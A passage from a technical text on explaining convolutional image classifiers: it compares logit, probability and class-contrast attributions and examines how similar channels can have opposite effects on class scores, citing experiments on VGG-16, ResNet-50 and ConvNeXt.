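Lerma and Lucas made this shift on purpose, and there is little reason to expect one as large from ordinary training. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $P_c-1$ for the correct class and $P_c$ for every other class, and these derivatives sum to zero. The derivative with respect to a last-layer weight is the logit's derivative times $F_k$, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of a channel's weights over all classes. Weight decay, which is often added to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so pulls this average towards zero.

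If the averages do reach zero, the mean of all the logits is the same for every image, and a channel's contributions average to zero over the classes at any depth. A negative contribution to the laptop logit then means that the channel supports "laptop computer" less than the average ImageNet class. This comparison is meaningful, so "meaningless on their own" is probably too strong for most trained networks. But the average covers dog breeds, vehicles, fruit and much else, so comparing a laptop with it does little to explain why the network didn't predict "remote control".

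Srinivas and Fleuret have their own explanation for why logit gradients look sensible in ordinary networks. They treat the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised density, a measure of how typical an image is of its class, so the logit's gradient shows how to make the image more typical. When they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, to bring this density closer to that of real images, the gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations. On this account, the texture channel's +2 correctly measures how much the photograph looks like a typical laptop, even though the texture doesn't help rule out a remote control.

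### Contrasting a class with all its rivals

A network with 1,000 classes has 999 possible rivals to "laptop computer". One way to summarise them is to start from the log-probability of class *t*:

$$\log P_t=S_t-\log\sum_s\exp(S_s)$$

Its gradient with respect to any activation is

$$\nabla\log P_t=\nabla S_t-\sum_sP_s\nabla S_s$$

The sum includes class *t* itself. Moving that term out and dividing by $1-P_t$ gives

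$$\nabla\log P_t=(1-P_t)\Big[\nabla S_t-\sum_{s\neq t}\frac{P_s}{1-P_t}\nabla S_s\Big]$$

The fractions $P_s/(1-P_t)$ sum to one, so the brackets contain the gradient of the target logit minus a weighted average of its rivals' gradients. Multiplying by the activation and summing over positions gives each channel's *weighted contrast*:

$$W_k^t=C_k^t-\sum_{s\neq t}\frac{P_s}{1-P_t}C_k^s$$

In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) proposed this weighting for heatmaps. They show that it is equivalent, up to a positive factor, to applying a gradient method to the probability instead of the logit, so it takes one backward pass for any number of classes.

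Two alternatives are to subtract the plain average of the other logits (*mean contrast*) or only the highest (*max contrast*). We can see how they differ by adding a third class, "banana", with weights of 0, 0 and −0.5 from the three channels. Its logit is −2. The probabilities are now 0.816 for the laptop, 0.182 for the remote control and 0.002 for the banana.

| Channel | Laptop logit alone | Max contrast (remote control) | Mean contrast | Weighted contrast |
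|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round buttons | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2.98 |
| Rectangular keys | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 4.48 |
| Shared key texture | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |

Mean contrast gives the texture channel a score of 2 because the texture distinguishes laptops from bananas, even though "banana" was never a likely answer. Weighted contrast gives the channel a score near zero.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, nevertheless recommend mean contrast for networks with many classes. They compared it with max contrast and with a version that subtracts the log-sum-exp of the rivals, a smooth approximation to their maximum. The gradient of the log-sum-exp version is exactly the bracketed expression above, so this version is the same as weighted contrast. They argue that the mean is more stable. If the rival logits are random draws from one distribution, their average varies less and less as the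 number of classes grows, while their maximum remains noisy. But the rivals of a laptop are not random draws. A remote control scores highly because it looks like a laptop in some respects, and averaging it with 998 unrelated classes removes the information that the contrast was supposed to supply. Piland and colleagues also favour mean contrast because its heatmaps can match those of ordinary Grad-CAM on unmanipulated networks. This match is expected if a channel's contributions already average to about zero over the classes, so the main benefit of mean contrast is protection against manipulation.

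Weighted contrast can also mislead, because differences of opposite sign can cancel. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that Grad-CAM applied to a probability is a sum of pairwise differences between class maps, each weighted by the rival's probability. If two rivals are equally likely, and a channel raises the target's score by 2 relative to one and lowers it by 2 relative to the other, its weighted contrast is zero. The channel could still matter a great deal to the answer.

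The factor $1-P_t$ shrinks the gradient when the network is confident. When the network is 99.9% sure, the gradient of the log-probability is a thousandth of the bracketed contrast, and the gradient of the probability is slightly smaller still. The gradients for all channels shrink by the same factor, so their signs and ranking on that image do not change. In an average over many images, though, confident predictions would contribute almost nothing. Dividing the log-probability gradient by $1-P_t$ solves this. So does taking the gradient of the log-odds, $\log(P_t/(1-P_t))$, because that gradient equals the bracketed contrast exactly.

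Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, discuss the same problem of vanishing gradients. They generally favour probabilities, but suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, while methods that average gradients along a path may be more robust with probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite pattern, in which Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better on probabilities and path methods did better on logits. One plausible reason for caution about using path methods with probabilities is that the rivals' weights and the factor $P_t(1-P_t)$ both change along the path, so the result is no longer proportional to the contrast at the actual image. The pairwise logit difference avoids this because its two coefficients, +1 and −1, stay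 fixed.

### Does the contrast change what the sign predicts?

Wang and Wang tested this by keeping parts of an image and blurring the rest. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on five datasets of similar-looking classes, such as bird species and car models, and used only images where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they made two heatmaps, an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap from the logit and a weighted-contrast heatmap. They then kept either the regions with positive values or those with negative values, and measured the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability.

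Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment on the bird dataset, CUB-200, with their own code. These are the results for the second most likely class:

| Regions kept | Ordinary map, Wang and Wang | Weighted contrast, Wang and Wang | Ordinary map, Eriksson and colleagues | Weighted contrast, Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
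| Whole image | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive regions only | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative regions only | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With the ordinary map, the sign made almost no difference. The class's share rose to about 0.41 whether Wang and Wang kept the regions that supposedly supported the class or those that opposed it. Both increases could come from the loss of information alone, which tends to bring two competing classes closer to an even split. With the weighted contrast, positive regions raised the share and negative regions lowered it, as expected.

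The sign of values on an ordinary class map can mislead when two classes compete. For one seabird photograph, the network gave a probability of 0.221 to black-footed albatross and 0.731 to northern fulmar. Blurring the regions with negative values on the ordinary albatross map should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013. Blurring the negative regions on the weighted-contrast map instead raised it from 0.221 to 0.835.

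In another experiment, Wang and Wang changed each pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of its score, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and nine convolutional networks. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy the most, while changes in the logit did not match changes in either. Eriksson and colleagues had to correct two errors in the published method to reproduce this. The largest permitted change per pixel was 0.003, not 0.001, and the equation for keeping pixels within their limits was wrong. With these corrections, they found that weighted and max contrast raised the probability and the accuracy, whereas the plain logit and mean contrast raised the logit. This result is close to guaranteed, because weighted contrast follows the gradient of the probability that the experiment measures. Eriksson and colleagues make this objection to the blurring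 results as well, but it is weaker there because blurring a whole region is a much larger change than a gradient describes.

The reproduction's heatmaps didn't look like the published ones and had much larger negative areas, perhaps because the original paper doesn't explain how they were drawn. The advantage of the contrast also mostly disappeared when one class dominated. On images where the second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class started with a share of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one, and keeping the negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many unlikely rival classes roughly cancel out in the weighted average, which leaves something close to the single-logit map.

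These experiments all score positions in an image, not channels. The same algebra applies to channels, because a Grad-CAM map is a sum of channel terms and the contrast can be computed for each term. But none of the experiments removed channels according to the sign of their contrast, so the evidence for channels is indirect.

### Rules that give every class the same map

Subtracting two classes' scores only helps if the scores differ. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that the positive-only rule of LRP often gives different classes nearly the same scores. They applied it to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with a different rule in the first layer. For each image, they made one heatmap for each of the top three classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical.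 On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the zebra and elephant maps each marked both animals.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs and max-pooling steps, which restrict relevance to the same neurons whatever the class. They extend the criticism to the plain gradient and to two modified versions of it, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Their argument explains why the same neurons have nonzero scores for every class, but not why the scores are so similar. In the laptop example, the same three channels have nonzero contributions to both classes, but for two of them the sign differs between the classes.

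A better explanation is how the positive-only rule affects the scores. Below the last layer, it splits each neuron's relevance into non-negative shares that don't depend on the class. If two classes start with the same total relevance, the difference between their relevance patterns can therefore shrink on the way down but never grow, whereas it can grow under rules that allow negative shares. This is another reason to compute channel scores near the output, especially with LRP.

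As a remedy, Gu and colleagues propose contrastive LRP, which separated the zebra from the elephant. It passes the target's logit down the network as usual, then passes the same amount down again from a stand-in for "not this class", and subtracts the second result from the first. The stand-in is either all the other classes, which share the amount equally, or the target class with the signs of its last-layer weights reversed.

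To test it on the ImageNet validation images, they found the highest-scoring point on each heatmap, covered the 9 by 9 pixels around it with the dataset's average values, and recorded how far the correct class's score fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
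| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The improvement over LRP is clear on AlexNet but small on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16, even though Gu and colleagues consider it unable to distinguish classes. The test measures how much the score falls for only one class, so a method can do well by finding pixels that matter to every class.

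Contrastive LRP also needs two adjustments before its signs are useful for channels. An analyst should skip the step that replaces negative results with zero, because it would discard every channel that favours a rival. The second problem is that both passes distribute the same total, so the results measure shares of relevance instead of effects on the logit difference. With the positive-only rule, passing down the laptop's logit of 4 gives the buttons, keys and texture 0, 2.4 and 1.6. Passing 4 down from the remote control gives them 2, 0 and 2. The differences are −2, 2.4 and −0.4, so the texture channel appears to favour the remote control when it favours neither. Passing down each class's own logit with the basic rule, then subtracting, gives the correct −3, 4.5 and 0. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar explanations, and a laptop and a remote control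 could well be such a pair.

### Sign collapse and independent outputs

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, distinguish two effects of the softmax on heatmaps. *Additive logit shift* is the change in a channel's apparent importance when its weights for all classes rise by the same amount. *Sign collapse* means that the sign of a contribution has no fixed meaning, since subtracting a large enough amount from the weights makes supporting channels appear to oppose the class. Both occur because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the original two-class laptop example, subtracting 1.5 from every weight gives laptop contributions of −4, −1.5 and −4, so every channel seems to oppose the laptop class even though its probability is still 0.82.

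To solve this, they freeze the original network and train a second classification head with the same design but fresh weights. The new head makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. A sigmoid function turns each logit into a separate probability, so adding the same amount to all logits would now change the predictions. A positive last-layer weight means the channel raises the probability of "laptop", whatever happens to the other classes. The original head still makes the prediction, and the new head supplies the heatmap.

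Oh and Noh evaluated the heatmaps by multiplying each image by its map and measuring how far the predicted class's score fell, so a smaller drop is better. On the bird dataset with ResNet-50, the average drop for class activation maps shrank from 44.2% to 13.9%. For Grad-CAM with VGG-16 on a dataset of car models, it shrank from 56.1% to 10.0%. However, with VGG-16 on the same cars, the drop for class activation maps rose from 31.5% to 43.6%, and two other methods got worse on the birds. These results contradict the paper's description of the improvement as "without exception".

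For channel attribution, the larger problem is that the new head has its own weights. Its contributions explain a different classifier that shares the original's features, and a channel could support "laptop" in one classifier and oppose it in the other. Oh and Noh also set negative weights to zero when drawing their maps, which removes all opposing evidence. Independent outputs are a good choice for someone designing a network who wants signs with a fixed meaning. For an existing softmax network, subtracting the logits is simpler and explains the network that made the prediction.

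Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, take the subtraction route. They start from HiResCAM, which multiplies activation by gradient at each position and adds up the channels. In a network with a linear last layer and no biases, the values on a class's map sum exactly to its logit. Setpal and Liu prove that adding any one pattern to every class's map leaves the predictions unchanged, so a single map could highlight any region at all. Their *ContrastiveCAM* for two classes is the difference between their maps, and the added pattern cancels. They also show that the complete set of differences determines the probability. The same holds for channels, with the sum over positions in place of the sum over channels:

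$$P_t=\frac{1}{\sum_s\exp\big(-\sum_kD_k^{t,s}\big)}$$

For the laptop and the remote control, this gives $1/(1+e^{-1.5})=0.82$ again. A last-layer channel whose pairwise contrasts are all zero does not affect the class probabilities for that image. A channel that contributes nothing to the target logit can still have a large effect on them through the logits of the other classes.

Setpal and Liu test a training method that uses these maps to penalise contrast values in the background of an image. They trained ResNet-50 on photographs of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, then tested it with the backgrounds swapped. Accuracy was 41.7% with ordinary training and 73.3% with the penalty, but on images with the usual backgrounds the penalty reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 94.4%. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 75.8%. Setpal and Liu note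 that their maps coincide with HiResCAM's on the two-class bird task, so the large gain there is little evidence for the value of contrasting classes, and the case for ContrastiveCAMs as explanations depends on the proofs.

### Sports car or convertible

In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) define a channel's *influence* as the gradient of a chosen output with respect to the channel's activation, averaged over a chosen set of images. The output can be one class's score or the difference between two classes' scores. For photographs that VGG-16 labels "sports car", they ranked the channels of conv4_1, a layer in the fourth of the network's five convolutional blocks, by their influence on the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score. To see what a top-ranked channel responded to, they measured each pixel's influence on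 that channel.

Leino and colleagues found that the most influential units depended on which output they explained. When they explained "sports car" alone on one photograph, the top two units responded to a wheel and to the side of the car, which a convertible also has. When they explained "sports car" rather than "convertible", the top unit responded to the hard top, as it did in most of the other photographs they show. This is the clearest demonstration that a pairwise contrast can find a distinguishing channel, but it covers only a few pictures of one pair of classes. They also did not remove the roof channel to see whether the network's answer changed.

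A channel's contribution is its influence multiplied by its activation. Influence alone describes what would happen if the channel became more active, even when the channel is inactive and contributes nothing, like the spaniel-snout detector on a photograph of a setter. Both numbers are useful, but only the contribution describes what the channel did on a particular photograph.

In a separate experiment, Leino and colleagues kept only the units with the most positive and the most negative influence on one class, and switched off the rest of VGG-16's first fully connected layer. For "chainsaw", the share of chainsaw images that the network recognised rose from 14% to 71%, compared with 21% when they chose units by activation. For "pelican", it rose from 65% to 95%, compared with 79%. They searched for the number of units that gave the best result, which inflates the figures for both methods,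 but choosing units by influence gave better results than choosing them by activation for all five classes they tested.

### Choosing the output to explain

The pairwise contrast is the right choice when the question names a rival class, as in "why a laptop and not a remote control?" It also suits most mistakes, where the natural comparison is between the correct class and the network's wrong answer. It is the safest basis for saying that a channel counts for or against a class, provided the statement names both classes.

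The weighted contrast without the factor $1-P_t$ is the right measure for explaining why the network chose a class over all the others. When one rival has nearly all the weight, the pairwise contrast gives almost the same numbers and is easier to explain. When several rivals share the weight, opposite effects may cancel in the average, so the pairwise contrast with each of these rivals is also needed.

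A single logit is the right choice when each class has its own sigmoid output. In a softmax network, a single logit can help locate the object, and Wang and Wang found that logit maps did this better than probability maps. But the sign of a channel's contribution to that logit is not enough on its own to show that the channel favours one class over another.

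## Telling apart channels that activate together

In a layer with 512 channels, several often have similar reference images (the dataset images that best show what a channel detects). These channels respond to similar inputs, but their outgoing weights can have opposite signs, so similar reference images are not enough reason to merge channels and inspect fewer of them.

### Similar maps, opposite effects

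Take a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer. On an image with four positions, two of its last-layer channels have the activation maps (3, 2, 0, 1) and (2, 3, 0, 1). The cosine between two maps is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they are never active at the same position. For these two maps it is

$$\frac{3\cdot2+2\cdot3+0\cdot0+1\cdot1}{\sqrt{14}\,\sqrt{14}}=\frac{13}{14}\approx0.93$$

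Both maps average 1.5. If a class has weights of +1 and −1 for the two channels, the first adds 1.5 to its logit and the second subtracts 1.5.

The two contributions cancel on this image, but that doesn't make the pair useless. On another image the averages might be 3 and 1, and the pair would then add 2. Two channels with opposite weights measure the difference between what they detect. This is easier to see if we split each pooled activation into a shared part *s*, such as the presence of buttons of any kind, and a part that is the channel's own:

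$$F_1=s+r_1,\qquad F_2=s+r_2,\qquad wF_1-wF_2=w(r_1-r_2)$$

The part the two channels share makes their maps look alike but has no effect on the score. The rest can be a small fraction of either channel's activation, so even a cosine similarity of 0.99 wouldn't show that one channel could replace the other.

Channels that activate together are redundant only if the layers above also use them in the same way. Suppose an analyst merges the two channels by replacing both values with their average. If their weights are +1 and −1, the pair then contributes zero on every image, and the network can no longer use the difference between them. If both weights are +1, the merger doesn't change the score.

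### Activation similarity

Achtibat and colleagues compare two channels by averaging the cosine over both channels' reference images. Let $z_m^q$ be the activation map of channel *q* on image *m*, after the ReLU, and let $X_q$ be the set of *k* reference images for channel *q*. The similarity of channels *q* and *p* in the same layer is

$$\rho_{qp}=\tfrac12\big(\cos_{qp}+\cos_{pq}\big),\qquad \cos_{qp}=\frac1k\sum_{m\in X_q}\frac{z_m^q\cdot z_m^p}{\lVert z_m^q\rVert\,\lVert z_m^p\rVert}$$

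The similarity ρ lies between 0 and 1 because activations after a ReLU are never negative. The paper's supplement uses 40 reference images per channel, a number it describes as arbitrary. To find clusters, the paper converts the similarity into a distance, 1 − ρ, and applies t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The paper notes elsewhere that t-SNE can distort neighbourhoods, so it is safer to check ρ itself before calling two channels similar.

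Averaging the two directions discards some information. Suppose channel *p* responds to any button and channel *q* only to the buttons of remote controls. Both are active on *q*'s reference images, so $\cos_{qp}$ might be 0.9. Many of *p*'s reference images show typewriters, where *q* is mostly silent, so $\cos_{pq}$ might be 0.3. Their similarity is then 0.6, the same as for two channels that overlap moderately in both directions. Reporting both cosines would show that *q* is a narrower version of *p*. (If *q* is completely silent on an image, the formula divides by zero, and the natural choice is to count that image as 0.)

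The cosine can also be high for channels with opposite patterns. The maps (5, 4, 5, 4) and (4, 5, 4, 5) have a cosine of 0.98, although each is high exactly where the other is low. Subtracting each map's mean first changes the cosine to −1. The problem matters most for channels that are active almost everywhere, and less in late layers, where many activations are zero.

Some channels that always activate together have a low cosine similarity, because the cosine compares their maps position by position. A channel for laptop screens and a channel for keyboards could both be active on every photograph of a laptop and still have a cosine near zero. An analyst can find such pairs by comparing pooled activations across many images.

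### The button and key filters

The best-known example of similar channels with opposite effects comes from VGG-16 with batch normalisation, a version of the network that also rescales each channel's values. In its last convolutional layer, features.40, Achtibat and colleagues found a cluster of similar filters around filter 446. The filters' reference images show typewriter and laptop keys, round buttons on remote controls and telephones, machine dials, and roof shingles photographed at an angle. The common theme seems to be buttons or small tiles.

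They picked out four filters whose reference images show buttons or keys and considered three hypotheses:

- The filters encode one concept jointly.
- The filters are partly redundant.
- The cluster helps the network to discriminate between classes.

To decide between these, they took photographs of remote controls and laptops, the two classes for which they found the filters most relevant. They compared the filters' activation maps with heatmaps from concept relevance propagation (CRP), which restricts LRP to the relevance that passes through a chosen channel. The activation maps were similar in part. On the remote control they show, all four filters are active along the diagonal at the centre of the image. The relevance was very different:

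| Filter | What its reference images show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None | Weakly negative or none |

Filter 446 matters little for either class but is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". The supplement is inconsistent about the filter's role for laptops, first listing it among the filters with mostly negative relevance and then stating that it receives none.

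Achtibat and colleagues conclude that filters with correlated activations don't necessarily encode redundant information or serve the same purpose. The relevance signs support this for the cluster as a whole, but some of its filters could still be redundant. Filters 7 and 94 both respond to round buttons, and their relevance has the same sign for both classes, so one of them might be largely redundant.

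The signs depend on only part of the LRP procedure. Achtibat and colleagues first merge each batch normalisation step into a neighbouring layer, which doesn't change the network's output. They then use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, except the first, where a flat rule divides relevance equally among the inputs. Only the epsilon rule affects the signs for the four filters, because they are in the last convolutional layer. Gradient times activation should give nearly the same signs, so the result is fairly easy to check without an LRP program.

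### Dog legs and cat faces

The same layer has other clusters, and the differences within them aren't always differences of sign. One cluster contains four filters for the legs of dogs and other animals. Achtibat and colleagues sort them by the colour and length of the fur:

| | Short fur | Long fur |
|---|---|---|
| Bright fur | Filter 282 | Filter 328 |
| Dark fur | Filter 359 | Filter 139 |

The paper then compares how strongly the network used these filters on two photographs of dogs. For a bright, short-haired dog, filters 282 and 328 had high relevance, which roughly fits their labels. For a brown, long-haired dog, judging by the labels, filter 139 should be highly relevant, but the paper reports high relevance for filters 282 and 359, both labelled as short fur. Either the labels are too simple or two photographs are too few to test them. In both cases, the paper reports differences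 in how much each filter contributes but doesn't mention filters that count against the class.

In another cluster, the filters change gradually from one concept to another. The first are filter 281, which responds to cat faces and fur patterns, and filter 289, which responds to close-ups of tabby cats. Nearby filters respond to Persian cats and pugs with large eyes, then to round shapes with dark dots, and eventually to objects of almost uniform colour. Each filter resembles its neighbours, but the first and last have little in common. Merging all the filters in such a cluster into one concept would group cat faces with plain coloured objects.

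### Testing the button and key result

The published evidence for the button and key filters is thin. Achtibat and colleagues show one photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop, and do not report how often the signs hold over a larger set. They also chose the two classes because the filters were especially relevant to those classes, which is a reasonable way to find an example but does not show how common opposite signs are among similar channels.

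Another problem is that the signs in the main comparison refer to each photograph's true class, so comparing a remote control explained as "remote control" with a laptop explained as "laptop computer" changes both the photograph and the class. A footnote in the supplement partly solves this. It reports, without giving numbers, that the signs also flip on photographs of laptops when the class being explained is "remote control". Filters 7 and 94 therefore count against "laptop computer" and for "remote control" on the same photograph, which is enough to show that they favour the remote control.

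A fuller test would use the pairwise contrast, the laptop logit minus the remote control logit. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class. An analyst could compute each filter's contribution to the contrast on all 100 photographs and report how often it has the expected sign, which is negative for filters 7 and 94 and positive for filter 357.

Neither the main text nor the supplementary note on this cluster reports switching off the four filters, so removal is the other missing test. The three hypotheses predict different results:

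- If the filters are copies, removing any one of them should move the contrast in the same direction.
- If they discriminate between the two classes, removing filters 7 and 94 should raise the contrast and removing filter 357 should lower it.
- If they encode something jointly, removing several at once should have an effect quite different from the sum of the separate effects.

Filter 446 is a useful control because it is active on the same keys and buttons as filter 357. Removing it should hardly change the contrast between laptops and remote controls, but should lower the "typewriter keyboard" score on photographs of typewriters. If removing filter 446 changed the contrast as much as removing filter 357, its relevance score would be misleading.

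Merging the filters' activation maps tests redundancy more directly. The analyst would rescale the four maps to a similar magnitude, replace each with their average, return them to their original scales and rerun the network. Averaging would preserve the shared response to buttons and remove the differences between the filters. If the network still distinguished laptops from remote controls as well as before, those differences would not matter much for that decision. Merging only filters 7 and 94 would test whether those two are interchangeable.

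### Evidence of redundancy

Some similar channels are probably redundant. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that dropout, which switches off random units during training, can lead a network to encode the same concept in several filters. A network that relied on a single filter for an important concept would do badly whenever dropout switched that filter off.

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, measured how many channels a classifier can do without. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher. It uses ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network with 1,024 channels in its final stage. The network stayed frozen while Shu selected a subset of these channels and trained a new linear classifier on their pooled activations. With only a tenth of the channels, accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 1.5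 percentage points:

| Test images | All channels | 10% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.23% | 87.50% |
| Dog breeds | 91.75% | 91.36% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 94.39% | 93.46% |
| CIFAR-100 with added corruption | 62.77% | 61.23% |

The selection method, CovVol, avoids similar channels. At each step it adds the channel with the most variance left unexplained by a linear combination of the channels already chosen. If two channels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is *r*, the second has an unexplained variance of $1-r^2$ once the first is chosen. With a correlation of 0.93, that is 0.14, so the method would usually pick a less similar channel even if it varied less overall.

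The choice of method made little difference until very few channels were left. With 2% of the channels, about 21, CovVol reached 82.20% on CIFAR-100, while random selection averaged 80.72% and the most active channels gave 80.17%. On the corrupted images, the figures were 51.96%, 50.99% and 48.98% respectively. The most active channels did worse than a random set, clearly so on the corrupted images, which fits the idea that highly active channels often duplicate one another.

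These results show that a small subset of channels contains most of the information needed to classify the images. They don't show that the original classifier used the other channels as spare copies, because the new classifier was trained with its own weights and could reconstruct a missing channel from several others. The experiment also doesn't identify which pairs of channels are redundant. On a test with 100 classes, confusing two similar classes more often would barely change the average accuracy, so a channel that mattered only for telling apart laptops and remote controls could easily look dispensable.

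### Grouping channels by contribution

Activation similarity can put channels with opposite effects in the same group. Grouping channels by contribution avoids this, because contributions also depend on the channels' output weights. In this invented example, three last-layer channels respond to two photographs of remote controls and two of laptops. The round-button and dial channels have weights of +1 to "remote control" and −0.5 to "laptop computer". The keyboard channel has the reverse. Each cell gives the pooled activation, then the contribution to the logit of the photograph's class.

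| Channel | Remote control 1 | Remote control 2 | Laptop 1 | Laptop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round buttons | 3, +3 | 2, +2 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Dials | 2, +2 | 3, +3 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Keyboard | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 3, +3 | 3, +3 |

Across the four photographs, the activations of every pair of channels have a cosine of 0.94 or 0.95, so all three channels appear to belong together. The contributions of the round-button and dial channels still have a cosine of 0.93, but each has a cosine of −0.64 with those of the keyboard channel, which separates the keyboard channel from the other two.

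For last-layer channels and a fixed pair of classes *t* and *s*, a simpler method is to group the channels by pooled activation and then split each group by the sign of the weight difference, $w_k^t-w_k^s$. This works because a channel's contribution to the contrast between the two classes is its pooled activation times this difference, which is the same for every image. If neither channel's weight difference is zero, the cosine between two channels' contributions across images therefore equals the cosine between their pooled activations, with the sign reversed if the weight differences have opposite signs. In earlier layers the gradient changes from image to image, so the analyst needs to compute the contributions separately for each image.

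### CODEC

Melander and colleagues automated the search for such groups with a method called contribution decomposition (CODEC). They took the integrated-gradients contributions they had computed for ResNet-50, with the highest logit as the output, and arranged them in a table for each layer, with one row per validation image and one column per channel. They then looked for *modes*, sets of channels that tend to contribute together.

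To find the modes, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few reusable components. If **c** is the list of channel contributions for one image, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf c}=\mathbf D\mathbf z$$

Each column of **D** is a mode, which assigns a non-negative weight to every channel. The list **z** gives the strength of each mode on that image. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, while a threshold sets weak modes to zero. The standard version has three times as many modes as channels. Averaged over layers, the reconstructions explained 85% of the variance in contributions. The same method explained 84% of the variance in activations, so the two were about equally hard to compress.

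Melander and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which compares the sum of the absolute values with the square root of the sum of the squares. With *n* channels:

$$\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert\mathbf c\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf c\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. By this measure, contributions were sparser than activations and became sparser in later layers. The class averages of contributions also varied in more independent ways than those of activations, which suggests that the weights above a layer separate channels with similar activations.

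Early channels tend to have positive and negative contributions of similar size. Melander and colleagues suggest that these opposing effects may remove the strong correlations between neighbouring edges and textures, as some retinal cells do. So it makes sense to compare the positive parts of two similar early channels separately from their negative parts. In deeper layers, where the two parts are less correlated, a single signed total is usually a better summary.

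To find which modes are related to a class, they correlated each mode's strength over all 50,000 images with whether the image belonged to that class. Modes based on contributions had stronger correlations than modes based on activations, especially in the middle layers. They also had stronger correlations than individual channels. A mode doesn't have to represent a whole class, though. Two of the modes most closely related to "violin" in the middle of the network responded to features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes.

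Some of the advantage over activations in class correlation is built in, because each contribution depends on the gradient of the highest logit. Melander and colleagues point out that the autoencoder never receives class labels, but its data already contain information about the class that the network predicted, which is usually the correct one. In the last layer, computing contributions amounts to multiplying the activations by the predicted class's weights. The removal experiments are therefore better evidence than the correlations.

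For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two most closely related modes, greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows and left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. In the opposite test, they kept only the selected channels and removed the rest. The remaining network could accurately classify only black widows. The advantage of choosing channels by contribution instead of activation, mentioned earlier, comes from a comparison across all 1,000 classes.

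### What CODEC misses about pairs of classes

The black widow result doesn't show that the selected channels distinguish black widows from similar animals. For the comparison across classes, Melander and colleagues measured side effects on a randomly chosen class, which will almost always be unrelated. ImageNet also has classes for tarantulas, wolf spiders and several other spiders. Channels that respond to spiders in general could pass this test without helping to tell a black widow from a tarantula.

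Using only the highest logit causes a similar problem. When the network classifies a photograph as a laptop, CODEC uses only the contributions to the "laptop computer" logit. It would therefore credit the shared key texture from the earlier laptop example and ignore a channel that only lowers the remote control logit. Melander and colleagues chose a single output because computing contributions to every logit would give a three-dimensional array too large to decompose.

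The published modes use only positive contributions, so they would separate the keyboard channel in the invented example from the other two, but they wouldn't show that the round-button channel lowers the laptop score.

An analyst interested in a particular pair of classes, such as laptop and remote control, could instead use the difference between their logits as the output. CODEC accepts any single number calculated from the logits, and the table stays the same size because each image still has one output. To keep the opposing channels, the analyst could give each channel two columns, one for the size of its positive contributions and one for the size of its negative ones. The modes would then show which channels jointly favour the laptop and which favour the remote control.

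### Cancellation of the shared scene

The two channels at the start of this section share part of their response, which cancels, while the part that differs affects the score. Shu argues that whole convolutional networks work in roughly this way. In Shu's account, every deep channel carries information about the entire scene, and the positive and negative weights for a class cancel most of it, leaving mainly the object.

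Shu's method turns each channel into a picture. It starts from the channel's activations and follows their gradients back to the pixels:

$$\sum_q h_q\,\nabla_X h_q$$

$h_q$ is the channel's activation at position *q*, and $\nabla_X h_q$ measures how that activation changes with each pixel. The raw result is too noisy to be useful, so the method rescales the signal at the boundaries between stages of the network and again at the pixels. Training adjusts only a scale and an offset for each rescaled map, so that the activity-weighted sum of the channel pictures resembles the original photograph.

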